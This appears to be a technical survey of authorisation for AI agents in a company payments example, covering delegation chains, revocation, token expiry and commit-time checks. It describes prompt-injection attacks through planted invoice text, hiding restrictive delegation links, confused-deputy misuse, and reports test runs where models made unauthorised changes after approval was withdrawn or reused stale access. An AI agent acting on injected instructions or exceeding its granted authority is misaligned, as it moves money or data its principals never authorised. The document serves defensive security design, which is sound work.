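The last rule guarantees that every chain ends. A token with a remaining depth of 3 can produce one with a depth of 2, then 1, then 0, and the last holder cannot delegate. The policy must also permit each type of agent to delegate to the next. The resource stays the same, so the payments agent could not use these rules to narrow "approved suppliers" to Belmont. It would need a separate token issued for Belmont from the start.

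When an agent presents a delegated token, the gateway starts with the last grant and works back. At each link it does the following:

1. It checks the delegator's signature.
2. It compares the grant with a snapshot of its parent's limits, taken when the delegation was made.
3. It checks whether anyone has revoked the grant.

The gateway checks the policy engine's signature at the root of the chain. If any check fails, the

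 whole chain is invalid, and the gateway never reuses the result of an earlier check. AgentCap treats a request for wider authority as malformed, so it would reject the grant that includes Delta without calculating what authority was left.

AgentCap's design assumes that attackers cannot forge signatures, bypass the gateway or compromise the policy engine, and that the policy is written correctly. In controlled tests of delegation, AgentCap rejected all nine attempts to escalate authority or reuse it in an unrelated session. Checking a three-level chain took a median of 0.15 milliseconds, so there is no need to skip links to save time.

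The larger tests of AgentCap used AgentDojo and InjecAgent, two collections of tasks in which planted text is meant to make an agent misuse its tools. With OpenAI's GPT-5.4, AgentCap reduced the success rate of attacks on AgentDojo from 33.2 per cent to zero, and the agent completed about 75 per cent of its tasks under attack with or without AgentCap. With GPT-4o, an older model, the attack success rate fell from 45.6 to 5.1 per cent. When there was no attack, AgentCap reduced task completion by 3.1 to 11.7 percentage points, depending on the model and benchmark.

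Each result comes from a single run, and the results are mainly evidence about checking tool calls, since the benchmarks do not focus on agents passing authority to one another. Nine rejected attempts and a suite of software tests are encouraging but modest evidence about delegation itself. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao leave delegation between separately run organisations to future work.

### Bounded Agents: narrowing outside the agents

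Muruaga (2026), in *Bounded Agents*, takes the calculation away from the agents. The system whose session budgets and forbidden combinations Zhou and Zhang describe also computes each agent's scope at the gateway:

scope of this agent = scope of the delegating agent ∩ scope of this agent's role.

Suppose the company's standard role for bank-transfer agents covers payments up to €20,000. If the payments agent has a limit of €10,000, the second agent's limit is also €10,000. A role wider than the parent's scope is normal here, whereas AgentCap would reject a delegated grant wider than its parent. The gateway also denies any action if authority is missing, ambiguous or unverifiable, or if the delegation chain is too long.

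Muruaga proves that, at each link in a delegation chain, a sub-agent can reach only resources that its parent could also reach. Each resource has a damage score between 0 and 1, and each agent has a ceiling on the total damage it may risk. A sub-agent has no permissions its parent lacks, and its ceiling is no higher. Whatever its parent has already used counts against that ceiling, so the sub-agent's remaining allowance cannot be larger than its parent's.

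The default settings lower the ceiling by 30 per cent at each link. If a person starts with a ceiling of 1.0, the first agent gets 0.7 and the second 0.49. In Muruaga's illustrative scoring, a production database scores 0.88 and a shared team document 0.40, so neither agent can access the database, but both can access the document if their scopes cover it. The theorem alone would also allow the ceiling to stay the same at every link, so this protection depends on the settings.

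The proof assumes that the gateway tracks consumption correctly and scores each resource consistently. Muruaga tested 99 chains of two to eight links, of which 23 should have passed and 76 should have failed. The system gave the expected answer every time. The tests included widened scope, exhausted budgets, expired grants and failed identity checks. But Muruaga wrote both the software and the scenarios, nobody has machine-checked the proofs, and none of the data comes from live use.

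A separate test inserted the attacker's tool call directly into the agent's work, as if the model had already obeyed. Across 609 combinations of task and attack, attempts to send data or money out fell to zero, destructive actions fell from 38.6 to 4.0 per cent, and manipulation, such as altering a scheduled payment, fell from 90.5 to 12.1 per cent.

The system also reduced completion of legitimate banking tasks, from 68.8 per cent to 50.0 per cent when it refused everything that needed approval, and to 58.8 per cent with simulated approvals. All of the system's restrictions contributed to this loss, so the figures don't isolate the effect of refusing broken chains.

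### A graph of who may act for whom

*Overlaying Governance* (Ibrahim and Li, 2026) describes a system that stores delegation in a live database instead of a token. The database is a graph in which Dana, her agents and the company's resources are points, and an arrow from Dana to the payments agent means that the agent may act for her. The system lets an agent open a folder only if a path leads from the agent back to a person who may open it. The agent must also have an active session in the part of the company that the folder belongs to.

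Their main theorem states that if the system permits an agent's action, then at least one person exists for whom all of these are true:

- the person has the permission,
- a path of valid delegations leads from the person to the agent,
- the agent has an active session in a suitable scope.

The proof depends on six assumptions about how an organisation adds agents to its existing rules. The new names must not clash with old ones, and agents must be distinct from the people already in the system. Each chain must start from a human, and the added rules must not treat that human as having more permission than they do. The rules must not refer to each other in circles. If permission passes from a folder to its contents, the original rules must already work that way.

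The theorem does not prove that each agent received less authority than the one before. Ibrahim and Li leave the ordering of scopes to the policy designer, because "narrower" means different things for payments and documents. They describe limits on chain length (a limit of zero forbids onward delegation, and a limit of one permits one further hop) but leave them out of the core model.

The speed tests used invented data modelled on Google Drive and Slack. In the largest Drive test, with 1,000 users, 500 agents and about 786,000 recorded relations, the median check took 6.8 milliseconds, about 30 per cent longer than without agents. The average time more than doubled, which suggests that a minority of checks were much slower. The chains extended at most two links beyond the first agent. The tests did not include attacks, so the security claim relies on the proof.

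When delegations are stored in a graph database, the gateway can distinguish a delegation that does not exist from one it cannot check. The agent has no authority if the database responds and contains no path from Dana, but its authority is unknown if the database is down. A token chain still works during that outage, but an agent may present it with a link missing.

### Four failures and what to do about them

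Suppose the payments agent gives a batch to a scheduling agent, which passes each transfer to the agent that calls the bank. The chain now has three grants, and it can fail in ways that need different responses.

| Failure | What the gateway has established | Default for a payment | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| A middle link is missing | The payments agent holds Dana's grant | Refuse and ask for the whole chain | Resend the link, or have the payments agent issue a new one |
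| A link widens scope | The signer tried to pass on more than it had | Refuse and alert staff | Find the cause, then issue a narrower grant |
| A link comes from an unrecognised domain | Dana's authority reached the last recognised agent | Refuse until the company has approved the outside party | Approve the domain, or use an internal agent |
| The chain is longer than policy allows | Every grant is genuine | Deny | Have an earlier agent act, or ask Dana for a direct grant |

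When the middle link is missing, the gateway has Dana's limit of €10,000 and the scheduling agent's grant of €4,000 to the last agent, but not the payments agent's grant to the scheduling agent. That grant might have a limit of €1,000, or might never have existed. The last agent may only have forgotten to attach it, so it makes sense to ask for it. If nobody can produce it, the payments agent can issue a replacement without involving Dana, because the gateway has verified the chain as far as the payments agent.

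A link that widens scope is different because no information is missing. If the payments agent signs a grant for €20,000, the gateway can detect that the agent had authority to grant only €10,000. *An Attenuated Delegation Profile for Automated Agents* (Hassan, 2026) requires a verifier to check every link and reject the whole chain if any link widens authority. Muruaga's method would cap the payment at €10,000. Capping suits a company that issues broad standard roles and expects the gateway to narrow them. If agents are supposed to write narrow grants themselves, an excessive grant suggests a fault or an attack, and the gateway should not approve payments under any part of that grant.

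The gateway may be able to verify the signature on a link from a domain it doesn't recognise. If the payments agent delegates to a contractor's agent, its grant can include the contractor's public key, which the gateway can use to check the next link. As with an unknown issuer, the company still has to vet the contractor before the gateway relies on that key. If no earlier link includes the key, the gateway has no proof that the contractor was given authority.

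Even if Dana wants to use the contractor, that may not be enough either, because her grant covers payments and perhaps not the choice of outside firms. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, say that an organisation can control all the agents it governs, but not all the agents in an environment it shares with other organisations. They recommend that a company identify where its control ends. For payments, that means agreeing beforehand which outside agents may act on its authority and who is responsible for them.

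The overlong chain has no unknowns and every signature is valid, but the gateway should still deny the request if, for example, the company permits three grants and the chain has five. Each extra agent is another place where an attacker could take control, as Muruaga notes, and the company sets the limit by how much of that risk it accepts. An agent within the limit can send the payment itself, or Dana can grant authority directly to the last agent.

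Under a strict limit on delegation depth, an agent that cannot delegate further might hand over its own key, which makes the chain look shorter and hides the real sender. The fifth condition then fails to catch the swap, for the same reason that a password login hides an agent. The refusal should therefore include instructions for getting a direct grant. No source here establishes the right limit. AgentCap's sample policy permits a depth of three, and Muruaga tested up to eight links without recommending that many.

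### Falling back to the authority still proven

A gateway could let an agent do whatever the remaining evidence supports instead of refusing outright. *Agent-ZTA* (2026) distinguishes the authority that a delegation confers from the part of it that an agent can currently exercise. Using this distinction, a gateway could suspend payments while a link in the chain is missing but let the agent keep reading invoices, without cancelling any grant.

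Stopping all of an agent's work over one lost link in its delegation chain wastes time, because most of that work is harmless. Frequent refusals also encourage staff to grant broader permissions. An agent that can still prepare its payment orders can send them as soon as the chain is complete. A gateway that treats every broken chain as misconduct may also punish agents that have done nothing wrong. AgentCap's default settings isolate an agent after three anomalies in a row, and a simple program could resend an incomplete chain three times within seconds.

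The gateway may give an agent too much authority if it treats the intersection of the grants it can see as "still proven". If *K* is that intersection and *M* is the missing grant, the agent's real authority is *K* ∩ *M*, which can be smaller than *K* but never larger. In the example above, *K* allows €4,000. If the missing grant has a limit of €1,000, the fallback gives the last agent four times its real limit.

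An attacker could exploit this by removing whichever link contains the tightest restriction. This is the attribute-hiding attack, except that the attacker hides a grant instead of a fact. It also breaks Tschantz and Krishnamurthi's safety condition, because the gateway, given only part of the chain, would allow a payment it would refuse if given the whole chain.

A safe fallback can include only actions the agent would be allowed to take regardless of what the missing link contained. For the last agent, that excludes everything that depends on Dana, because the missing link might not exist. The agent can still use permissions it has in its own right. For instance, if the company lets all its registered agents read the status of invoices, the agent should keep that access even when the chain is broken.

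The authority proven before the gap belongs to the payments agent. The gateway can accept a €3,200 payment if the payments agent requests it itself, but it should not extend that authority to an agent further down the chain. For the same reason, if a chain is too long, only the agents within the limit keep their authority, and if a link leads into an unrecognised domain, authority stops at the last recognised agent.

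The last agent's authority from Dana can be calculated only in the case of the widened link, where every grant is visible. Even then, if an agent's authority is reduced silently, the agent may plan a job around €20,000, complete part of it and be refused at the final step. It is better to report the reduced limit before work starts. For a payment, a deletion or a change of bank details, accepting a suspicious grant usually just avoids a short delay, which is a small benefit compared with the possible loss.

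### Why a valid chain can carry the wrong request

A confused-deputy attack uses an agent's real authority for someone else's purpose. The name comes from Norm Hardy's 1988 paper about a compiler that had permission to write to a system directory. A user without that permission named the directory's billing file as the compiler's output file, and the compiler overwrote it. The system allowed this because it checked only the compiler's permission.

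This problem can also occur at Dana's company with the second agent, which works for all three finance managers. Suppose a colleague who may delegate payments of only up to €2,000 asks the agent to pay an invoice for €4,500, and the agent attaches a grant it received through Dana's chain. The signatures are correct, the scope narrows and the short chain ends at Dana, but she never asked for this payment.

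Ibrahim and Li's theorem would not exclude this, because it requires only that some person with the permission stands behind the agent. The check includes the agent, the action and the resource, but not the person who asked. Their example shows a related limit. A document containing malicious instructions can't make a document-reading agent change the company's code, because that agent lacks the permission. But if that agent passes the instruction on and the planning agent accepts it, the planning agent could delegate the change to a coding agent through a valid chain.

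*Delegation Without Trust* (2026) describes an attack in which the agent is authorised but the use of its permission is not intended. It lists traceability to a human grant among the requirements that address this attack. Traceability helps investigators and limits which permissions an attacker can exploit, but it cannot establish why the agent used its permission on a particular occasion.

In Muruaga's test of 510 InjecAgent cases where a single tool call caused the harm, 60.4 per cent of the attacks still succeeded with the full set of forbidden combinations in force. The actions were within the agents' scope, and the system did not check details such as who would receive a payment. The test assumed that the model had already followed the attacker's instruction, so the figure shows how much an attacker can do with authority that passes the structural checks, but doesn't predict how often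 agents fail in ordinary use.

One defence is to tie each grant to the request it serves. The second agent would keep the three managers' work in separate sessions, and the gateway would accept Dana's grant only for a task that started with her. AgentCap enforces this kind of separation. It also lets one agent give another information without giving it authority, so a message from the colleague's session would not let the second agent use Dana's limit.

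Session separation doesn't help when a forged invoice brings the malicious instruction into Dana's own task. AgentCap therefore checks where important details came from. Its policy can mark a payment's recipient as sensitive and the text of an invoice as untrusted. The system then rejects the payment if the account number appears only in the invoice, but accepts it if the number also appears in Dana's instruction or a trusted company record.

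This check depends on correct labels. Some of the attacks that still succeeded against GPT-4o used details the policy had not marked as sensitive, or planted values in fields that nobody had marked as untrusted. At Dana's gateway, the supplier register would have to count as trusted for ordinary payments to work, so a false account number that a fraudster got into the register would pass the origin check. The seven-day rule would delay the payment, but the real supplier would learn of the change in that time only if someone told it.

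## When expiry or revocation status is unknown

A delegation chain can pass every structural check and still depend on a grant that is no longer in force. Dana's grant runs until 18:00 and the second agent's until 16:00, but at 15:30 Dana spots a forged invoice and withdraws her grant. At 15:35 the second agent submits a transfer with a correctly signed token that has 25 minutes left. The gateway has to check three things before it sends the money.

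| Question | Where the answer is | Default for a payment if unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Does the grant have a time limit? | In the token | Refuse and ask for a token with an expiry |
| Has the limit passed? | In the token, compared with a reliable clock | Refuse and ask for a fresh token |
| Did someone withdraw the grant earlier? | In a current record outside the token | Refuse and allow a retry once the record is reachable |

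### A token without an expiry

Many agents carry tokens in the JSON Web Token (JWT) format. RFC 7519, the general JWT standard, makes the expiry field optional, but RFC 9068, a stricter profile for OAuth access tokens, requires it. A token that declares the RFC 9068 profile but has no expiry is malformed, and the gateway should reject it. Other JWTs without an expiry may still comply with RFC 7519, so the gateway needs a rule for handling them.

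Suppose the company lets tokens live for at most one hour, and a token without an expiry arrives at 15:10.

| Reading of the missing expiry | Token issued at 14:30 today | Token issued three weeks ago |
|---|---|---|
| Never expires | Accept | Accept |
| Already expired | Refuse | Refuse |
| Issue time plus one hour | Accept until 15:30 | Refuse |

Companies often accidentally accept tokens that have no expiry. Many JWT libraries check the expiry only if the field is present, so a token without one passes, much as Cedar skips a forbid rule that reads a missing field. A thief could then use the token until somebody noticed and revoked it. Rejecting tokens with no expiry is safe but breaks every older system whose issuer never filled in the field.

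The third reading needs an issue time, which RFC 7519 also makes optional. If that is missing too, the gateway has no starting point and should refuse. It should not start counting when it first sees the token, because a thief could keep a token for months and still get a full hour at each gateway. When both times are present, the gateway can use

effective expiry = min(stated expiry, issue time + local maximum),

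which also guards against an issuer that sets an expiry ten years away.

The earliest expiry in a delegation chain applies, so Dana's 18:00 limit still holds if the payments agent's grant has no expiry. For payments, the company controls its own issuer and can require every grant to include an expiry. A locally set maximum lifetime suits harmless reads from older systems that the company cannot change. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) recommends that every grant an agent carries specify its expiration, the resource, the permitted operation and any limits on values.

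### Clocks that disagree

The issuer sets the expiry by its own clock, and the gateway reads it against another. Let *δ* be the largest likely difference between them. At gateway time *t*, a token with expiry *E* is

- in force if *t* + *δ* < *E*,
- expired if *t* − *δ* ≥ *E*,
- unknown otherwise.

If the clocks may differ by up to a minute, a token that expires at 16:00 is certainly in force before 15:59 and certainly expired from 16:01.

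RFC 7519 lets recipients allow some leeway, usually no more than a few minutes, which means accepting tokens in the doubtful interval. An extra minute matters little for a token that lasts an hour, but five minutes of leeway doubles the life of a five-minute token. For payments, the gateway can refuse from 15:59 onwards, and agents can avoid most refusals by renewing their tokens early.

A company's own servers rarely need minutes of leeway for clock differences. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, estimated that the clocks of two synchronised virtual machines in one cloud zone differed by less than 0.85 milliseconds.

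A larger error in the gateway's own clock is more dangerous. If the gateway restarts with last week's date, tokens that expired days ago look valid, and new tokens appear to have been issued in the future. An issue time a few seconds ahead is normal, but if tokens from several issuers are all days ahead, the gateway should stop payments until it has reset its clock from a trusted source.

### How revocation checks failed on the web

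Websites have dealt with revocation for decades. A site proves its identity with a certificate, in which a certificate authority vouches that a public key belongs to the site. If someone steals the matching private key, the authority revokes the certificate, but the thief's copy still has a valid signature and may not expire for months.

Authorities at first published lists of revoked certificates, but these grew long. The Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP) let a browser ask about a single certificate and get one of three answers:

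- Good: the authority has not revoked the certificate. This answer need not mean that the authority ever issued it.
- Revoked: the authority has withdrawn the certificate, permanently or for the time being.
- Unknown: the responder does not recognise the certificate, usually because it does not serve that issuer.

Browsers often got no answer when they checked whether a certificate had been revoked, and they commonly loaded the page anyway. They had practical reasons for failing open. A browser that refused would have blocked every site using a certificate authority whose responder was down. Hotel and airport networks block most traffic until a user signs in, so a browser might have to open the secure sign-in page before it could reach any responder. Users who saw a site fail in one browser but work in another would probably blame the browser that failed.

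This left users unprotected when they most needed the check. To exploit a stolen certificate, an attacker usually has to intercept the traffic between the user and the site, and from that position can also block the OCSP request. In 2009 the security researcher Moxie Marlinspike showed that an attacker could instead forge the protocol's unsigned "try later" reply, and browsers would still connect. In 2012 Adam Langley, a Google engineer, explained why Chrome would stop making such checks by default, comparing them to a seat belt that snaps in a crash. The checks also slowed pages down and revealed to the certificate authority which sites people visited.

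Browsers have since moved to locally stored revocation data. Chrome downloads a selected list, and Firefox uses CRLite, a compressed data set meant to cover all revoked public certificates. Checking a certificate then needs no network request, but an attacker who blocks updates can leave the browser with an old copy of the data.

Certificates have also become shorter-lived. Let's Encrypt, a non-profit authority that provides free certificates, issued its first six-day certificate in February 2025. Two months later, certificate authorities and browser makers agreed to cut the maximum lifetime of public certificates in stages, from 398 days to 47 by 2029.

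On 6 August 2025 Let's Encrypt shut down its OCSP service, which had handled about 340 billion requests a month at its peak that year. It gave privacy as the main reason. It still publishes lists of revoked certificates, which browsers can use to build their local revocation data.

Failing open is harder to justify for Dana's gateway than for a browser, because the gateway queries one identity service on the company's network, while a browser has to reach many certificate authorities over unreliable connections. An attacker with a stolen token has the same motive to block the check as one targeting a browser, so the gateway should refuse a payment if the service does not respond. If the service responds but has no record of the grant, waiting will not help, and staff should find out where the token came from.

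### Counting the calls a withdrawn token still allows

A company can estimate its exposure to a late revocation with one multiplication:

further calls = call rate × time the withdrawn token still works.

At 50 calls a minute, a token with 60 minutes left allows 3,000 further calls, and one with 5 minutes left allows 250. *VERA* (Liu, Yu and Jiang, 2026), a paper on revoking delegations between agents, also counts the time that news of a revocation takes to spread. This delay matters if the news reaches the issuer late, because the issuer may keep issuing new tokens until then. With five-minute tokens and a two-minute delay, the total is 50 × 7, or 350 calls.

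Reducing the exposure costs messages. The table assumes 1,000 agents that each make 50 calls a minute, and ignores delays inside the issuer.

| Method | Messages an hour | Further calls per agent |
|---|---|---|
| One-hour tokens, no status check | 1,000 renewals | Up to 3,000 |
| Five-minute tokens, no status check | 12,000 renewals | Up to 250 |
| Status check on every call | 3,000,000 checks | Only calls that have already passed the check |
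| Pushed notices, with a heartbeat every 30 seconds | 120 heartbeats per gateway, plus the notices | About 25 |

Checking every call minimizes exposure but makes all work depend on the status service. The company can limit that dependence by checking only risky calls. If one call in a hundred is a payment, checking payments takes 30,000 requests an hour, and the other calls can rely on short-lived tokens.

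Pushing notices takes far fewer messages, but a gateway that has missed a notice looks the same as one that had none to receive. The heartbeat, a regular message that includes the number of notices sent so far, makes missed notices detectable. If a heartbeat fails to arrive or its count does not match the number of notices received, the gateway's revocation data may be out of date, and the gateway can stop payments. Liu and colleagues use a related method to stop anyone from passing off an old revocation log as current. Each signed checkpoint contains the number of entries and a hash, or digital fingerprint, of the log's history, so a gateway can reject a log shorter than one it has already received.

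The number of calls is only a rough guide to the harm. A further 250 invoice lookups may cost nothing, while 250 payments of €3,200 come to €800,000. A cap on total spending limits the loss however late the revocation arrives. If Dana's grant has a shared cap of €10,000 a day, the agents can spend only what remains of it that day. With single-use tokens, such as AgentCap's for sending money, each withdrawn token allows at most one transfer.

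### Ending a grant when its purpose ends

An agent may need access for five minutes but keep it for an hour because nobody knew in advance how long the job would take. *Lingering Authority* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) describes PORTICO, a system that ends a coding agent's temporary access when the subtask that justified it is finished. The agent receives a handle, a reference that works for one resource and one kind of effect. PORTICO cancels the handle after a trusted event, such as a passing test that PORTICO launched. The agent's claim to have finished neither ends nor prolongs its access.

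The main experiment compared PORTICO with a system that issued the same grants at the same times but never withdrew them. Both completed all ten runs and stayed within the task's scope. When the agent later tried to reuse its access, PORTICO refused all ten attempts and the other system allowed all ten. In six further cases, a live model used a handle once and then received a planted instruction to use it again after the subtask had ended. PORTICO blocked all six attempts to change files, alter version-control data or send data over the network, while the comparison system carried them out. These were targeted tests, so they don't show how often agents misuse old access in ordinary work.

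Ending access early also stopped some legitimate work. In supplementary tests on real software projects, PORTICO completed 31 of 42 combinations of task and model, while the system that never revoked access completed all 42. Some grants closed too soon, some tasks had no trusted way to reopen a grant, and some agents didn't ask for a new one. A company that closes grants early therefore needs a quick way to renew them.

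A grant can also become doubtful because the agent has changed. While Dana's grant is in force, the agent may acquire tools, learn skills or change how it works, and none of this will appear in the grant's expiry time or revocation record. *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (Zhang, 2026) proposes a fixed ceiling on the agent's authority that only the user can set. The agent's authority can shrink freely below that ceiling but can grow only on specified evidence, and evidence the agent produces can never raise the ceiling. Dana's company could apply a simpler version by tying each grant to one release of the payments agent, so that an updated agent has to request a new grant.

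### Which agents lose their authority

Revoking one grant may affect several agents, and an agent may have authority from more than one source. Suppose Dana's payments agent and a colleague's agent both delegate to the second agent, which delegates to a contractor's agent. Dana's payments agent then withdraws its grant.

VERA treats the delegations as a graph in which each arrow is a grant. Let reach(*G*) be the set of agents that a path of valid grants connects to a trusted root. If *e* is the withdrawn grant, the agents that should lose their authority are

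reach(*G*) ∖ reach(*G* ∖ {*e*}).

An agent loses its authority only if every path to it includes the withdrawn grant. The second agent and the contractor's agent both keep their authority here because the path through the colleague remains.

A simpler system might cancel everything below the withdrawn grant, which would stop the colleague's payments too. Another might cancel only the agents in the company's own records. If the colleague's grant did not exist, the contractor's agent should lose its authority, but this second system would leave it active.

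Liu and colleagues measured both errors with LangGraph, a framework for building agent workflows. They ran 25 combinations of workflow and input 20 times each, then replayed 1,960 withdrawals. Cancelling everything below the grant gave the correct result in 35.7 per cent of cases. Cancelling only within one organisation was correct in 49.0 per cent, and it missed agents in all 880 cases where the loss of authority should have reached another organisation. In the 320 withdrawals where a shared agent still had another valid path, VERA always preserved that agent's authority, while cancelling everything below the grant never did.

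Simultaneous withdrawals can cause a different error. If Dana and her colleague both withdraw their grants at 15:30, a system that evaluates each withdrawal separately will find that the other path is still intact and cancel nothing. In randomly generated graphs, this mistake left agents with authority they should have lost in about 21 per cent of sampled cases. The gateway has to remove both grants from the graph before checking who is still connected.

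The experiments ran a real framework on workloads built for the test, and the repetitions show only that the results are stable. VERA assumes that any one path is enough, so a policy that requires two managers to agree would need a different calculation. VERA works out the consequences of a withdrawal once notice of it has arrived, but does not deliver that notice.

### Queued actions and sub-agents

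An agent that keeps its authority through the colleague may still have one of Dana's payments in its queue. It should not finish that payment under the colleague's grant, since the colleague never asked for it. The graph shows which agents may continue, but not what happens to work they have already started.

Zhu and Wang (2026) examine that work in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*. If Dana orders the payments agent to stop at 15:30, the money may still move even if the controlling software reports that the stop succeeded.

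| What the software reports | What may still happen |
|---|---|
| The agent has acknowledged the cancellation | A sub-agent continues with its part of the job |
| The agent's process has ended | A transfer already in a queue goes out |
| The issuer has revoked the token | A second token derived from it still works, or another service completes a transfer it has already accepted |

In the protocol, the issuer first retires the current version of Dana's grant so nobody can derive new authority from it. Each system that can produce an effect then installs a fence, a rule that blocks any further action under the retired version. The protocol accounts for every action a system accepted before its fence and for every message in transit between systems. A shared agent may continue a piece of work under someone else's grant only after a new authorisation decision, which must cover the same operation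 and replace the old authority in a single step.

Zhu and Wang include messages in transit because separate status reports can miss them. One service may report an empty outbox just before it sends a payment, and the next may report an empty inbox just before the payment arrives. Both reports are accurate, but together they wrongly suggest that no payment is pending.

The protocol returns one of three results: the old grant can no longer have an effect, it still can, or the evidence is insufficient. A timeout never counts as success. If the bank gave Dana's company no way to query or block a pending transfer, and no expiry or final receipt for it, the protocol could not certify that her payments had stopped.

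Zhu and Wang tested the design in 17 local cases. In the main ones, a worker scheduled an action, acknowledged a cancellation and then submitted the action anyway. The system accepted it in both runs that relied on cancellation alone and in one that retired the grant without a fence. It rejected the action in both runs with a fence, after a restart, and when a process with outdated records tried to submit it. A separately written checker reached the same outcome in all 17 cases and rejected 44 altered run records. The actions were inert entries and no outside service took part, so the tests support the protocol's logic but don't show how it would work with a real bank.

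At Dana's company, each queued transfer should carry the identifier of the grant that authorizes it, and the gateway should check that grant when the transfer leaves the queue. A stored record that the payment was allowed at 15:10 is not enough. Tokens for sub-agents should carry the same identifier, so that blocking the grant once stops both the queued transfers and the sub-agents.

### Checking again at the moment of effect

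Even a very recent check can be out of date by the time the agent acts. The gateway might confirm the grant at 15:29:59, Dana might withdraw it at 15:30:00, and the transfer might leave at 15:30:01. Security engineers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use error. To prevent it, the system has to check the grant and carry out the action in one step that no other change can interrupt, such as a single database transaction.

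Santos-Grueiro calls this commit-time authorisation and sets five conditions, all of which must hold for the same grant. The grant must be in force, the facts it relied on must be unchanged, any earlier steps must be complete, the request must match exactly what the grant covers, and the path by which the action arrived must not have been cancelled.

Without that last requirement, a system could combine parts of two invalid grants. Suppose Dana grants a payment to Belmont while the supplier's register entry is at version 7. The entry changes to version 8, and she issues a second grant for the new version but then withdraws that grant. A gateway that checked each condition separately would find one grant in force and another that matches the current entry, and would send a payment that no valid grant covers.

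In one of the study's experiments, five models worked through 18 tasks whose instructions permitted a change only while the approval and its conditions still held. During the work, someone withdrew the approval or altered a relevant fact. The table shows how many runs ended in an unauthorised change when the service did not recheck. Each cell covers 36 runs, except those for Claude Fable 5, whose provider declined some requests.

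| Model | No signal | Notice of the change | Status tool available |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 | 0 | 22 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 | 10 | 32 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 | 15 | 26 |

Telling agents about a change clearly helped. A status tool helped only if the agent used it. GPT-5.6 Sol queried it after the change in 34 of 36 runs, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 did so in 12. With no signal, the agents could not detect some changes, so those failures were not errors of judgement. Some notices came too late. In 12 of Qwen's 15 failures with a notice, the model had submitted the change together with the preparatory step, before any notice could arrive. The tasks were synthetic and ran once per condition, so the exact counts matter less than the pattern.

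The service that applied the rule at the moment a change took effect made no unauthorised changes, which follows from its design. A separate test with two services better shows which checks are sufficient. When the revocation came after an ordinary recheck, the change went through in all 15 runs. Checking only that the target record was unchanged also failed, because withdrawing an approval doesn't alter the record.

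When two services cannot share a transaction, the service that holds the grant can issue a reservation, a single-use permit for one exact action, which the other service uses up as it makes the change. The reservation can remain valid after the grant is revoked. If it lasts *τ* seconds and each clock is accurate to within *ε*, the change can occur up to *τ* + 2*ε* after the reservation was issued. A one-second reservation can therefore allow the change up to about one second after revocation.

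A shorter reservation narrows the gap but can expire before legitimate work is finished. With 16 workers acting on separate records on one virtual machine, 95.5 per cent of actions finished within a limit of 100 milliseconds. When the limit was 300 milliseconds, at least 99.69 per cent finished in every repetition. Compared with a simpler authoriser that used the same reservations, the study's checking software added less than a millisecond on average to a process of 47 to 57 milliseconds.

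The bank is outside the company's control and may not accept such reservations. If it doesn't, the gateway should make its final check at the last point where it can still withhold the order. After that, revoking the grant will not cancel the transfer, so Dana has to ask the bank to cancel it.

If the second agent loses the bank's acknowledgement of a transfer and Dana has since withdrawn the grant, the agent may ask the bank what happened but must not send the order again. A second attempt is a new action and needs a grant that is still in force.

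Revoking access also does not delete information that an agent has already copied. Zhou and Zhang note that a cached result can survive the loss of access to its source. If the second agent copied Belmont's bank details at 15:10, withdrawing its access at 15:30 stops further reads but leaves the copy, which the company has to find and delete separately.

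## How requiring approval differs from denying

At 15:10 the gateway receives two payment orders for Belmont, an approved supplier, one for €8,000 and one for €12,000. It sends neither to the bank. The €8,000 order requires approval and can go ahead as soon as Dana confirms it. The gateway denies the €12,000 order, and Dana's confirmation would not change that, because her grant to the agent stops at €10,000.

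Requiring approval blocks a request until it receives the specified approval, whereas no approval within the same process can lift a denial. After a denial, Dana can still write a new grant with a higher limit, even five minutes later. That would be a new permission, which the identity service issues and records, and the agent would have to submit a new request under it.

The agent can keep a held order while it works on other invoices, but keeping a denied order would be pointless. If the gateway held both orders, Dana would receive a question even though her answer to it would make no difference. If it denied both, the agent would not learn that one confirmation would release the €8,000.

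### Two readings of "Dana has approved it"

Zhou and Zhang's definition of approval covers both confirming a sensitive operation and extending a grant. These are different powers, and a policy has to choose between them. Leaving aside the seven-day rule for now, let *G* mean that Dana's grant covers the payment, *S* that the amount is at most €5,000, and *A* that Dana has approved this payment.

If approval is a further condition on a permission that already exists, then

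allow = *G* AND (*S* OR *A*).

If approval is itself a source of permission, then

allow = (*G* AND *S*) OR *A*.

| Payment | Dana's answer | Approval as a condition | Approval as a source |
|---|---|---|---|
| €8,000 | None yet | Hold | Hold |
| €8,000 | Yes | Allow | Allow |
| €12,000 | None yet | Deny | Hold |
| €12,000 | Yes | Deny | Allow |

The two formulas give the same result for every payment within the grant, so a company that tested its gateway only with €8,000 orders could not tell which formula it had installed.

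Dana's company treats approval as a condition. The grant still sets the limit, so one careless tap on her phone can cost at most €10,000. Treating approval as a source of authority is more convenient, since Dana can approve an unusually large invoice without writing a new grant. But the limit is then whatever Dana herself may pay, perhaps €50,000, and the gateway has to look it up. Dana also needs to know that she is giving the agent authority it did not have. A company that wants both can offer them on separate screens, one for confirming a payment and another for issuing a one-off grant.

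### Other demands that resemble approval

Approval is one kind of step-up requirement, a demand for stronger or more recent evidence before an action goes ahead. Another is step-up authentication, which demands a stronger or more recent login. *OAuth 2.0 Step Up Authentication Challenge Protocol* (Bertocci and Campbell, 2023) defines how a server asks for one. The server refuses the request with an error code meaning that the user's login was insufficient, and it can specify which login methods it accepts and the maximum number of seconds since the user last logged in. The program sends the user to the issuer to log in again, receives a new token that records the login method and time, and repeats the request. Renewing a token does not change the recorded login time, so an agent cannot use renewal to make an old login look recent.

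A new login at 15:12 is good evidence that Dana was present then, but no evidence that she saw the €8,000 order. If she logs in because a program asked her to, the agent could use the resulting token for a payment she has never heard of. Login and approval work well together because the login establishes who the approver is and the approval records what she decided.

An agent that gets error 403 from a Model Context Protocol server needs a token with a wider scope (the range of actions it permits). The new token permits every action in that scope until it expires, while an approval should cover only one action. Bertocci and Campbell allow a server to list the missing scopes in the same message that requires a new login. Dana should then be able to see that she is widening the agent's access as well as logging in.

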